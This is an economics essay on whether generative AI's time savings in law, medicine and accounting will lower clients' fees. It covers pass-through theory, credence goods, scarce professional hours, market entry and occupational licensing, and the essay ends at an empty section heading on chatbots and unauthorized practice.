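# Why automating professional work may not lower its price, and what that means for the spread of AI

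## What professional fees pay for

People buy professional services such as law, medicine and accounting from trained specialists because they lack the knowledge to do the work themselves or because the law does not let them. The specialist's time is a large part of the cost in all three fields, and since about 2023 generative AI, software that drafts text and analyses documents on request, has cut the time that many tasks take. Whether clients and patients pay less as a result depends on what their fees cover.

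Researchers have measured how much time AI saves in several kinds of work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, worked much faster, at about the same quality. Nielsen and colleagues tested 206 law students on reading legal complaints and found that AI highlighting cut the time by 30%, while AI summaries alone saved no time. In medicine, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without a "scribe", a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. With the scribe, doctors spent about 73 seconds (28%) less on each patient's record. That would save about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift if they used it for all 20 patients.

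Clients have seen little of this on their bills. In October 2025 the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), the professional body for companies' own lawyers, published a survey of 657 in-house legal staff in 30 countries. Nearly 60% had noticed no savings from their outside law firms' use of AI. Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*, an article on the same survey, reports that only 7% had seen the total cost of a matter (a case or job) go down. The most common explanation, from 63%, was that it was still early, but 58% also said that law firms had not adjusted their prices. The survey is a year old. It is good evidence that clients had not noticed savings, but weaker evidence that firms were keeping them, because 59% of respondents did not know whether their firms were using AI on their work at all.

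Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the pattern could last. They claim that advanced AI, however capable it becomes, will not by default get people the legal results they want at lower cost.

### The parts of a fee

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains that it calculates a doctor's fee as a weighted sum of three things: the clinician's work, the expenses of running the practice, and liability insurance. Lawyers and accountants have no official formula, but their fees cover much the same things. If we split the work into routine production and judgment, and add the markup, a professional fee has five parts: routine production, judgment, practice expenses, liability insurance, and markup.

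Routine production is searching, reading, drafting, note-taking and data entry. The time savings above come from this work, which is also where AI cuts costs most.

Professionals use judgment to decide which legal argument to make, whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy, or whether a company's estimate of its unpaid debts is believable. AI helps with these decisions too, but it also creates more work that requires judgment, because someone has to check its output. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of accountants using AI software in which senior staff stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted entries the system had flagged as uncertain, and they gained less from using it.

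Part of a professional fee pays for responsibility, the promise to answer for mistakes. A lawyer who signs a court filing, or a firm that signs an audit report, can be sued or lose a licence over it, and the fee helps cover insurance and the care that keeps claims rare. AI changes this part of the fee least, because whoever signs is still liable for a draft that AI wrote. If AI reduced errors, though, insurance might eventually get cheaper.

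Much of a lawyer's fee pays for finding clients and administration. Curl and colleagues cite 2017 figures from Clio, which sells practice-management software to law firms. In an eight-hour day, the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. The average rate was $260 an hour, but they say the lawyer effectively earned $25 to $40 an hour, because the rest of the day went on finding clients, managing the office and chasing payment. They concede that AI could lower these costs even if it did none of the legal work.

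Lawyers may already be spending less of their day on unbilled work. Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026) puts the billable share of the day at 28% in 2016 and 39% in 2025, and projects 42% for 2026. That means a lawyer worked about 3.6 hours for every hour billed in 2016 and would work about 2.4 in 2026, a third less. AI cannot be the whole cause, since most of that decade came before firms had it. The drop lowers clients' bills only if firms also lower their rates.

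The last part of the fee is the markup, the gap between the price and the cost of supplying one more unit of the service. Some costs, such as office rent and advertising, do not grow when a firm takes one more client, so the markup has to cover them before any of it is profit. AI does not shrink the markup, and if production gets cheaper while the price stays the same, the markup grows by the full difference.

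If routine production accounts for $400 of a $1,000 fee and AI halves that cost, the seller saves $200. Even if the seller passed all of that on to the client, the price would fall by only 20%. The price cut a client can reasonably expect is therefore smaller than headline figures for time saved on a task, sometimes much smaller.

### Four prices that people confuse

Arguments about whether AI has made a service cheaper often go wrong because the two sides mean different prices. They may mean the price per hour, per task (one motion, one scan, one tax return), per case (everything the client pays from start to finish) or per outcome.

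The last of these rests on a distinction that Curl and colleagues draw between outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what the work produces, such as contracts, motions and briefs. Few people want these for their own sake. They want outcomes, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. Similarly, investors want accounts they can trust rather than an audit file, and patients want to recover rather than to have a scan.

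A hypothetical lawsuit shows how much the four can diverge. A lawyer charges $400 an hour, and a motion that used to take five hours now takes one. Because motions are cheaper, both sides file more of them, and the client's side needs 40 instead of ten. The other side uses the extra motions slightly better, so the client's chance of a good settlement falls from 50% to 40%.

| Price | Before AI | After AI | Change |
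|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour | $400 | $400 | none |
| Per task (one motion) | $2,000 | $400 | down 80% |
| Per case | $20,000 | $16,000 | down 20% |
| Per good outcome (cost of a case divided by the chance of success) | $40,000 | $40,000 | none |

The numbers are made up, but Curl and colleagues expect the same mechanism in litigation, where the value of a lawyer's work depends on how it compares with the other side's. Their argument is weaker for work with no opposing side, such as their example of estate planning. There, a cheaper task should mean a cheaper outcome unless something else keeps the price up.

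The distinction also changes how to read some of the survey evidence. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* covers a Clio survey in which 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had made no pricing changes in response to AI. This does not necessarily mean they kept the savings, because many of these firms charge by the hour. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that among small and midsized firms, those billing only by the hour outnumber those billing only flat fees by nearly five to one. According to the Clio survey, an hourly firm that finishes a five-hour job in one hour without changing its rate has given the client an 80% discount on the task. Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international firm, told Bloomberg Government in *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms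 and Clients* (2026) that its hourly clients pay less in this situation because it bills the hours worked. The cost of the whole case may still not fall.

Doctors usually charge a fee for each visit or procedure. A doctor who saves time on notes has no reason to charge less for the visit, and may see more patients instead. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a multisite study in which clinicians with AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records per eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about half an extra patient a week. Most of the saved time evidently didn't go to extra visits. It may have left doctors less tired, a benefit that isn't reflected in the bill.

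### Quality that clients cannot check

Buyers of most things can punish a seller who charges too much for poor work. Economists distinguish goods that buyers can judge before paying (a desk), goods they can judge after use (a restaurant meal), and credence goods, which they can hardly judge even afterwards. Much professional work is a credence good. A patient whose test comes back clear does not know whether the test was necessary. Investors who read a clean audit report cannot tell whether the auditor looked hard or barely looked. A client who wins a case may have won despite the lawyer, and Curl and colleagues note that even other lawyers often cannot tell.

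The seller of a credence good can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or billing for more than was done. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests generative AI in the standard economic model of such markets, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out in 2006. Experts post prices for a cheap and an expensive treatment, and clients choose an expert without knowing which treatment they need. When experts are liable, meaning they must supply a treatment that solves the problem, the model predicts that self-interested experts will always overcharge, billing for the expensive treatment even when the cheap one was enough.

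In the same model, overcharging does not make experts rich. They compete for clients by lowering their posted prices until, even with the overcharging, they earn only slightly more than they could elsewhere. Under those assumptions, a fall in costs would lower what clients pay, because an expert who kept the saving would lose clients to one who passed it on. Hidden quality alone is therefore not enough to keep prices up.

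In the model, clients meet an expert once and compare posted prices, but real clients often choose by reputation. Curl and colleagues mention the prestige of a lawyer's law school or judicial clerkships, which clients use as stand-ins for quality they cannot observe. Clients who choose this way may take a low price as a sign of poor quality. A commentary by Artificial Lawyer, *Should Clients Expect Price Cuts Due To Legal AI?* (2026), likens elite New York firms to Gucci. It says these firms would not think of cutting fees, and that their clients, large companies and banks, may not want them to because they are partly buying exclusivity. This is one trade writer's opinion about the top of the market, and it seems unlikely to apply to a family that needs a will.

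Sellers can also vouch for their work by accepting liability for it. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reviews the economics of warranties, where this is an established way to signal quality that buyers cannot see, because a promise to pay for failures costs less for a seller who seldom fails. Clients therefore have a reason to keep paying a professional to sign work that software drafted.

### Who pays and who sets the price

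In law, the client usually pays, and the firm proposes a price that the client can negotiate. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) notes the American Bar Association's core rule that fees must be reasonable for the difficulty of the case and the time and attention it needs. In US medicine, the patient rarely pays the whole fee and the doctor rarely sets it. Medicare pays from a price list that a government agency draws up, and only about 1% of doctors other than paediatricians had opted out of Medicare in 2024. Private insurers negotiate their rates with providers, and MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, observes that providers who have merged into larger groups often have more bargaining power. Insurers may also base their own price lists on Medicare's, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments*. In accounting, the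 company under audit negotiates and pays the fee, although the audit is largely for investors and lenders and the law often requires one. For tax returns and advice, the client pays and can usually shop around or do without.

### Pass-through, and the case for expecting lower prices

In economics, pass-through is the share of a change in a seller's cost that shows up in the buyer's price. If AI saves an accountant $200 on a job, pass-through is 25% if the fee falls by $50 and 100% if it falls by $200. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for Britain's competition authority at the time, describes it as what happens to a firm's prices after its costs change.

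The usual expectation is that pass-through will be high. If a task becomes cheap to do, competitors can undercut a seller who keeps charging the old price. In a perfectly competitive market, prices fall until buyers receive the whole saving, and some real markets come close. The consultancy Oxera cites an official inquiry into British petrol retailing that found pass-through of nearly 100%.

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus concluded that nearly all the gain from new technology in the US between 1948 and 2001 had gone to consumers through lower prices. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the work, he estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain as extra profit at first, but that this advantage shrank by 20% a year, leaving them about 2.2% of the total. Anyone who expects professionals to keep the savings from AI has to explain why their markets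 would be so different from the rest of the economy. Possible explanations are that professional services are harder to compare and harder for newcomers to offer. Nordhaus's figure is an average over all private business outside farming, most of which sells things that buyers can compare and newcomers can freely offer. Legal advice varies, its price isn't posted, and newcomers need a licence to sell it.

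Competition is nonetheless arriving. *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes a legal market in which established firms now face new ones built around AI. Clients can also do more for themselves. Clio reports that 24% of US adults have already used AI to answer a legal question, and in the Association of Corporate Counsel survey, 64% of in-house staff were using AI, aiming to rely less on outside firms. More than a third expected AI-driven competition to lower their costs.

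At least one client has already won a lower fee by making this argument. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to share the savings from AI and threatened to go elsewhere. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well by now, so the cut may not all come from AI savings. Grant Thornton replied that fees reflect both expert judgment and the cost of the technology, and KPMG itself says that building and running AI systems adds costs.

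KPMG also knows what an audit costs to produce, which few clients can know. Companies without that knowledge have mostly kept paying more. A survey of the European market published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in every country but one.

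## How a fall in costs reaches the price

Economists first worked out the theory of pass-through for taxes, by asking how much of a tax on sellers ends up in the buyer's price. The same reasoning covers any change in marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A new $10 tax on each set of accounts raises the fee by as much as a $10 rise in the cost of preparing them, and a $10 saving lowers it in the same way. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extended the theory from perfect competition, where no seller can influence the price, to monopoly, where one seller sets it, and to the cases in between.

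### Competitive markets

In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If people buy 2% fewer wills when the fee rises by 1%, the elasticity is 2. Demand is elastic if the figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1%. It is close to zero for a profession whose members are fully booked, and high for a business that can quickly hire and train more staff.

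The formula is:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

When costs fall, sellers want to sell more, and the price drops until buyers take the extra. The price falls less if buyers respond strongly to a price cut or if sellers have little extra to offer. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, a $1 saving lowers the price by 50 cents. If the supply elasticity is 4 instead, the price falls by 80 cents. If sellers can supply any amount at the same marginal cost, buyers get the whole dollar. The share of the saving that reaches buyers should grow with time, because supply usually becomes more elastic. Lawyers can only work longer hours this month, but law schools can train more of them over a decade.

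The formula applies when costs fall for every seller. RBB Economics stresses that the result is very different when only one firm makes the saving. In a perfectly competitive market, that firm is too small to move the price, so it keeps the whole saving. In a standard model where a few firms sell the same service and choose how much of it to supply, the pass-through rate for one firm's saving equals the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. With four firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price falls by 80% of a saving that all four make, but by only 20% of a saving that one makes alone. Firms that adopt AI early can therefore keep most of the benefit until their rivals catch up.

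### Monopoly and markets with few sellers

A monopolist that lowers its price wins new buyers but earns less from those it already had. How far it cuts the price when its costs fall depends on the curvature of demand, meaning how buyers' response to a price change varies with the price. Suppose a monopolist charges $700 for a service that costs $400 to supply, and AI cuts the cost to $200. The new price differs greatly between three textbook demand curves.

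| Demand curve | What a price cut does | New price | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each $1 off adds the same number of buyers | $600 | 50% |
| Exponential | Each $1 off adds the same percentage of buyers | $500 | 100% |
| Constant elasticity | Each 1% off adds the same percentage of buyers | $350 | 175% |

With linear demand, a monopolist's most profitable price is halfway between its marginal cost and the price at which nobody buys, here $1,000, so the price falls by half of any saving. With exponential demand, the monopolist adds $300 to its marginal cost whatever that cost is, so the price falls by the full saving. With constant-elasticity demand, it charges a fixed multiple of its marginal cost, here 1.75 times, so a $200 saving lowers the price by $350.

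At the starting price of $700, all three markets have the same cost, the same markup and the same elasticity (about 2.3). A seller's market power and its clients' current price sensitivity are therefore not enough to predict how much of a saving the clients will receive. As a rough guide, Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through should be higher for niche products that some buyers value far more than others, and lower for practical products that save every buyer about the same amount. On that reasoning, a monopolist in high-stakes litigation might pass on more of a saving than a monopolist in routine bookkeeping. This is a conjecture, and RBB found in 2014 that economists had seldom measured the curvature of demand in real markets.

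When a monopolist passes on 50% of a small cost saving, its profit still rises by about as much as if it had left its price alone, because the extra sales make up for the lower price. Clients' gain comes on top of that, so pass-through of 50% does not mean that the monopolist and its clients split the saving equally.

Between the two extremes, more sellers usually means higher pass-through. In the model of firms selling the same service, with linear demand and constant marginal cost, buyers get 50% of an industry-wide saving with one seller, 67% with two, 75% with three and 90% with nine. Pass-through instead falls as the number of sellers rises if demand is curved enough that a monopolist would pass on more than the whole saving, as in the constant-elasticity example.

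*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) describes a computer simulation of two firms that use pricing algorithms. After the researchers cut both firms' costs, one firm lowered its price by 56% of the saving and the other by 44%. The simulation covered only one size of cost cut and left out licences, reputations and negotiated fees, so the result at most suggests that two sellers can keep much of a saving instead of passing it on to customers.

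These models mostly assume one price for one service, but two clients can pay very different fees for similar legal work. *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion* (2026) extends the theory to such markets. In its framework, market structure determines how margins vary between sellers, and the curvature of demand determines how those margins turn into prices. Competition can also affect sellers differently. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a premium law firm that loses its most price-sensitive work as cheap rivals improve, then raises its price for the clients who stay.

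### The ceiling set by cost shares

Even if sellers pass on all of a cost saving, the price falls only in proportion to how much total costs have fallen. If the automated tasks make up 30% of a firm's costs, the price can fall by at most 30%, which would require AI to do those tasks for free. If AI halves the cost of those tasks, the limit is 15%. If sellers pass on only half of that saving, the price falls by 7.5%.

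When sellers keep their markup constant in dollars, the price falls by a smaller percentage than costs do. Suppose a $1,000 fee consists of $700 in costs and a $300 markup. Cutting the costs by 30% saves $210, so the price falls by 21%. It falls by 30% only if the seller also shrinks its markup in proportion. *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (Sangani, 2024) found that petrol and food sellers come closer to keeping the markup constant in dollars. When a commodity's cost rose by $1 per unit, they eventually raised the price by $1 too, which was a smaller percentage increase. Professionals may price differently, but a fee that falls by a smaller percentage than costs does not by itself show that the seller kept any of the savings.

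National statisticians use the same arithmetic. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) breaks down each industry's price growth into the growth of its input prices, weighted by their shares of cost, minus productivity growth. The breakdown also shows how a price could fall by more than the 30% limit, which assumes that the remaining inputs cost as much as before and that the percentage markup does not shrink. If professionals' hourly pay falls, or competition reduces the markup, the price can fall further. If the remaining work becomes more expensive, perhaps because senior staff who check AI output are in demand, the price will fall less.

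The AI supplier may also keep some of the saving. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopoly supplier that charges as much for its AI as the skilled labour the AI replaces would have cost. A law firm buying from that supplier would have no saving to pass on. If AI suppliers compete, the price of AI falls to what it costs to produce. Real suppliers probably lie somewhere between these cases. Pass-through rates multiply along a supply chain, so if an AI supplier passes on half of a saving and a law firm passes on half of what it receives, the client gets a quarter of the original saving.

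### Savings in fixed and marginal costs

Fixed costs, such as office rent, do not grow with each extra client. In the standard theory, a change in fixed costs does not affect the most profitable price, at least while the number of firms stays the same. The monopolist in the table would still charge $700 if its rent fell by $5,000 a month, because the rent does not affect whether one more sale adds to profit.

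AI lowers both marginal and fixed costs. Drafting a contract faster reduces its marginal cost, while automating the firm's own accounts or marketing mostly reduces fixed costs. The difference matters for the unbilled part of a lawyer's day, where Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan saw room for AI to save money, because savings there may be large without changing the price soon.

Adopting AI also adds costs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms' use of AI was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions. A firm that pays a flat monthly subscription to save hours on each case has raised its fixed costs and lowered its marginal cost. Theory predicts a lower price even if the firm's total costs have barely changed. It also predicts that small firms will find the subscription harder to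 cover, because they spread it over fewer cases.

Fixed and marginal costs are hard to separate in professional work. When AI shortens a case, a firm that pays its lawyers salaries saves money only once it can take more cases with the same staff or employ fewer people. Costs that look fixed can also count as marginal when a contract covers a large volume of work, as Cornerstone Research's *Defining Marginal Costs in High-Stakes Merger Reviews* (2026) shows using hospitals. By the same logic, a company that hands a law firm all its employment disputes for a year can bargain over the staff and office space the firm would need for them, while a person who wants a single will drafted cannot.

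Nilausen, in *Navigating potential inconsistencies in assessments of pricing incentives*, points out that competition authorities presume in some types of case that fixed costs hardly matter for prices, and in others that they are critical. Nilausen argues that how much they matter depends on the industry and the firm. In practice, many businesses set prices by adding a margin to their average cost, including rent, so a saving in fixed costs could reach their prices sooner than the theory predicts.

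### When professionals' hours are the scarce input

The law limits who may practise law or medicine, and training takes years, so professionals are scarce. Prices can still fall, because AI lets the same number of people handle more cases.

Suppose the lawyers in a town work 1,000 hours a week and each case takes ten hours, so they handle 100 cases. AI then cuts the time per case by 40%, to six hours. If the lawyers fill all the freed time with new clients, they can handle about 167 cases, two thirds more. To attract those clients they have to lower the price, and by how much depends on the elasticity of demand, which this example assumes is the same at every price.

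| Demand elasticity | Price per case | Lawyers' income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | down 23% | up 29% |
| 1 | down 40% | unchanged |
| 0.5 | down 64% | down 40% |

If the elasticity of demand is 2, the price has to fall by 23%, because a small cut brings in many new clients. If it is 0.5, the price has to fall by 64%, which is more than the fall in hours. The ceiling from cost shares does not apply here, because lawyers' hourly rate also falls. Lawyers could charge a high rate partly because their hours were scarce, and AI has made those hours less scarce.

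This seems to conflict with the competitive formula, which gives a pass-through of zero when professionals are fully booked, but that formula deals with savings in money. If the court stopped charging lawyers $100 to file each case, fully booked lawyers still couldn't take more cases, so they could leave the price unchanged and keep the $100. A saving in hours, by contrast, would let them take more cases.

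A limited number of professionals therefore keeps prices up only if they spend the hours freed by automation on something other than new clients.

Professionals may use the time they save to work less. If demand is inelastic, they have a collective reason to, since filling all their freed hours with new clients would cut their hourly income by 40% in the example. But each lawyer still gains from taking one more client as long as the fee is worth the time. A whole profession will therefore work less only if its members coordinate or many of them prefer shorter hours. As the previous section noted, clinicians with AI scribes saved more time than they spent on extra visits, which may reflect such a preference. If the lawyers in the example used half of their freed hours for new clients and took the rest off, they would take a third more cases. The price would fall by 13% with an elasticity of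 2 and by 44% with an elasticity of 0.5.

Lawyers can also spend the saved hours on more work for each case. If a lawyer uses the four saved hours for further research and another round of drafts, the case takes ten hours again, the town's lawyers still handle 100 cases, and nothing pushes the price down. The client may get a better result, or the extra work may only make the file longer. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares online freelance jobs that involve AI with jobs that do not. Hourly rates differed little, but clients bought substantially more hours per contract on the AI-related jobs. People may be using AI to attempt more, but AI-related projects may have been larger anyway, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference.

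If an insurer or government fixes the price, the time AI saves can go to treating patients in the queue. Suppose the fixed price is low enough that 150 patients a week want an appointment, but doctors can see only 100. When AI raises capacity to 167, the queue disappears. Patients wait less, but the price stays the same. If 200 patients a week wanted appointments, 33 would still go without.

### How entry wears markups down

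Prices may still fall over time, even if professionals at first keep part of the savings from AI. Keeping the savings widens their margins, which attracts newcomers who undercut them. RBB notes that the reverse happens when costs rise. Sellers who absorb part of the increase see their margins shrink, and some leave the market. Pass-through should therefore be higher in the long run than in the first few years, which is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators' extra profits erode over time.

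A new seller needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) used this requirement to measure competition without data on most sellers' prices. They counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists and other sellers in 202 isolated American towns and estimated how many residents a town needed to support one seller, two sellers, and so on.

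Suppose a dentist has fixed costs of $200,000 a year and earns $100 per customer before those costs. The dentist needs 2,000 customers to break even. If a second dentist arrives and both charge the same price as before, the town needs 4,000 customers to support them. If competition instead halves their profit per customer, each needs 4,000 and the town needs 8,000. Bresnahan and Reiss found that the number of residents needed per seller rose with the second seller, so they could infer that competition had cut margins.

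They found that nearly all the change came with the second and third sellers. Once a town had three to five sellers, another made little difference. Price data from one of the industries showed the same pattern, although prices levelled off above those in a competitive city market. *Entry and Competition in Local Hospital Markets* reports a similar result for American hospitals, where a fourth hospital in a market had little estimated effect.

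These results support the case for expecting lower prices, since a few real competitors seem to be enough to bring margins down. But most cities have far more than three law firms and three accountants, so if markups there are still high, a lack of firms is unlikely to be the reason. Bresnahan and Reiss chose to study sellers of narrowly defined services in towns where they could identify every competitor. A client with an unusual legal dispute finds it much harder to compare lawyers, and may have only one or two serious options even in a city full of them.

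The dentist example also shows how savings in fixed costs can eventually reach clients. If AI halved the dentist's fixed costs to $100,000, 1,000 customers would be enough to break even at the same profit per customer. The town could then support more dentists, and competition among them would lower the price even though the cost of treating one more patient had not changed. *Entry, Exit, and the Determinants of Market Structure*, a study of American dentists and chiropractors, found that the one-off cost of setting up a practice also affects entry, and that newcomers become less likely to enter as the number of existing practices grows. A newcomer with cheap AI still has to find clients, win their trust and, in much of law, medicine and auditing, hold a licence.

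## Licences and other limits on who may sell the work

Licences are one of several legal limits that can keep cheaper sellers out of professional work. Entry licences restrict who may join an occupation, scope-of-practice rules restrict which tasks each occupation may perform, and ownership rules restrict who may own a firm and share in its fees. For some work, the law also requires a named professional to sign the result and take responsibility for it. Legislators can lift one of these limits without lifting the others, and each affects AI in a different way.

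### How each limit can keep prices up

An occupational licence is legal permission that a person needs to sell a given service. It slows entry, because anyone attracted by high fees must first spend years qualifying. Stephen and Love (1998), reviewing the economics of regulating lawyers, point out that slow entry produces large rents (income above what would keep sellers in the market) only if members of the profession have the exclusive right to do the work and something holds down the number who qualify. American medicine fits this description better than American law, since the American Bar Association never controlled the number of new lawyers as the American Medical Association controlled the number of new doctors. The number of university places can also limit entry. In a study of competition in the Irish professions, the consultancy Indecon (2003) found that a shortage of places on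 an optometry degree was holding back entry while practices struggled to recruit.

Licences exist because clients who cannot tell good lawyers from bad ones will pay only an average price, and the good ones may then leave the market. A minimum standard can prevent this. But a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, according to a 1979 model by Hayne Leland that Stephen and Love discuss.

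Scope-of-practice rules restrict people who already have a licence. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can diagnose and treat patients, but many US states require them to have an agreement with a doctor first. The agreement may oblige the nurse to consult the doctor or have the doctor review patient records, according to *Nurse Scope of Practice and Collaborative Agreements* (Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh, 2025), a paper from a legal group that campaigns against such restrictions. Some states require an agreement for everything a nurse practitioner does, others only for prescribing. Some let nurse practitioners work independently after a set number of supervised hours.

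The doctor's time adds to the cost of the nurse's work, and the need for a willing doctor makes it harder for nurses to open rival practices. These rules are meant to stop people from attempting work they cannot do safely. They matter more as AI improves because, as the economist David Autor argues, it may allow people with less training to do work that once needed an expert. Curl and colleagues cite his argument in favour of new kinds of legal provider. If the law still reserves the task for the expert, a less trained person using AI cannot compete, even though they cost less.

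In most US states, lawyers may not share legal fees with nonlawyers or let them invest in the firm. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that these rules keep firms small and inefficient. She estimates that large businesses with central billing, marketing and customer service could deliver legal work for $30 to $50 an hour instead of $260. This seems to assume that the time lawyers now spend finding clients and collecting payment would almost disappear. AI strengthens her argument in one respect, because building a good legal AI product has a large fixed cost, which companies usually cover with outside investment and many customers.

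Ownership rules are meant to stop investors from pressing professionals to put profit ahead of clients. Irish law similarly barred companies from practising dentistry, on the grounds that the dentist must take final responsibility for the patient. Indecon thought compulsory insurance could protect patients just as well, and that the ban kept out practices that might have been more efficient.

A duty to sign sets a minimum price for the work. Suppose software drafts a document for nothing, but a lawyer who charges $400 an hour must spend half an hour checking it before signing. The client pays at least $200, however good the software gets, unless checking becomes quicker or the lawyer's rate falls. The duty gives an injured client someone to sue and the signer a reason to be careful. Repealing it would matter less than repealing any of the other limits, because many clients, and the investors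 who rely on audits, would still want the signature.

### What licences do to prices and quality

The most direct evidence on scope-of-practice rules comes from well-child visits, the routine check-ups for American children. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare the price of these visits under stricter and looser rules for nurse practitioners. It found that strict rules raised the price by 3–16%. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests that patients were switching from doctors to nurse practitioners. The study found no sign that the rules affected outcomes related to quality or safety.

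In a 2016 study listed in NCSBN (2024), a presentation to a symposium of the US nursing boards' national council, Stange used a national household survey and found that letting nurse practitioners prescribe had minimal effect on prices. This may be compatible with the price effect that Kleiner and colleagues found. Stange looked only at prescribing, while Kleiner and colleagues looked at independence more broadly and at a single standard visit, where a small difference in price is easier to detect.

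The same presentation cites evidence that granting nurse practitioners independence led to more regular use of primary care and fewer emergency visits. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* compares children in states that granted independence with children elsewhere, before and after the change. Parents in the reforming states began to rate their children's health more highly. Parents' ratings are a rough measure, but these results don't support the fear that patients would suffer.

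Much broader evidence comes from *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). Many occupations need a licence in only some states. Dental assistants, for example, need one in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Kleiner and Soltas compared similar workers across states and occupations, and measured how strict the rules were by the share of workers with a licence. They assumed that, apart from the rules, an occupation was not unusual in the states that licensed it.

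| Effect of licensing an occupation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hourly wages | up 15% |
| Hours per worker | up 3% |
| Number of workers | down 29% |
| Total value of the trade to workers and consumers | down 12% |

Kleiner and Soltas estimated that consumers lost less than the higher wages suggest, because licensing also made them willing to pay more for the work. This offset 80% of the rise in price, so a buyer whose bill rises by $15 because of licensing is $3 worse off. Workers bore 70% of the total loss, because higher wages covered only about 60% of what the required training cost them. People already working in an occupation when it becomes licensed often get a licence without the training, which helps to explain why they support licensing.

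These estimates cannot settle the matter for doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state for comparison. The best evidence against licensing comes from occupations where the case for it is weakest. Kleiner and Soltas found that the more widely states licensed an occupation, the more its licence raised buyers' willingness to pay. Extending that pattern to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated a rise of 50%, enough for licensing to leave people better off overall. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data and assumes that buyers know what they are getting, which clients of lawyers and doctors often don't. It is still a serious answer to the claim that licences only raise prices.

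The evidence on licensing in law is thin and contradictory. Several older American studies found fewer lawyers and higher incomes in states that did not recognise other states' licences. A 1995 study by Lueck, Olsen and Ransom found little sign that licensing raised legal prices, and states where fewer candidates passed the bar exam had more lawyers per head. But it also found lower fees where more candidates passed, as critics of licensing would expect. Maheshri and Winston (2014), in *An exploratory study of the pricing of legal services*, noted that Americans spent about $200 billion a year on legal services, yet researchers knew little about what determined lawyers' prices.

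### When English solicitors lost a monopoly

England and Wales are a rare case of a government ending a profession's exclusive right to a service. Until the mid-1980s, only solicitors, the lawyers who deal directly with the public, could charge for conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house from seller to buyer. The Administration of Justice Act 1985 created a rival occupation, licensed conveyancers (Hansard, 1990), and the first of them were in business by 1987.

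*Competition in Conveyancing* (Domberger and Sherr, 1987) analysed solicitors' charges from 1983 to 1985 and found that the threat of new competitors was changing fees before any had opened. Solicitors still charged some clients much more than others for similar work, however. In a 1986 survey, solicitors reported cutting fees because they expected the new competition.

*The impact of competition on pricing and quality of legal services* (Domberger and Sherr, 1989) found that fees had fallen and that quality, measured by the time a transaction took, had improved. Solicitors gained the right to advertise and quote fees in the same period, so these changes cannot be attributed to the newcomers alone. Some lawyers disagreed that quality had improved. According to an article in The Independent, fees had fallen so far that solicitors took on too many cases and left whole transactions to unqualified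 secretaries.

In 1989, solicitors' fees were lower where licensed conveyancers had set up than where they had not. By 1992, fees had risen faster in the places with licensed conveyancers, who had begun to set their fees much as solicitors did. Stephen and Love suggest that the threat of entry restrained solicitors more than actual entry did. Licensed conveyancers sell little besides conveyancing, so they have as much reason as solicitors to want high fees for it.

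Competition had still hurt solicitors. According to The Independent's *Law chief seeks end to cut-price conveyancing*, firms complained in the 1990s that it had eroded a once very profitable business, and Martin Mears, the president of their professional body, promised rules to stop cut-price work. A recession was also reducing their income, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the newcomers caused.

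### Chatbots and the unauthorized practice of law

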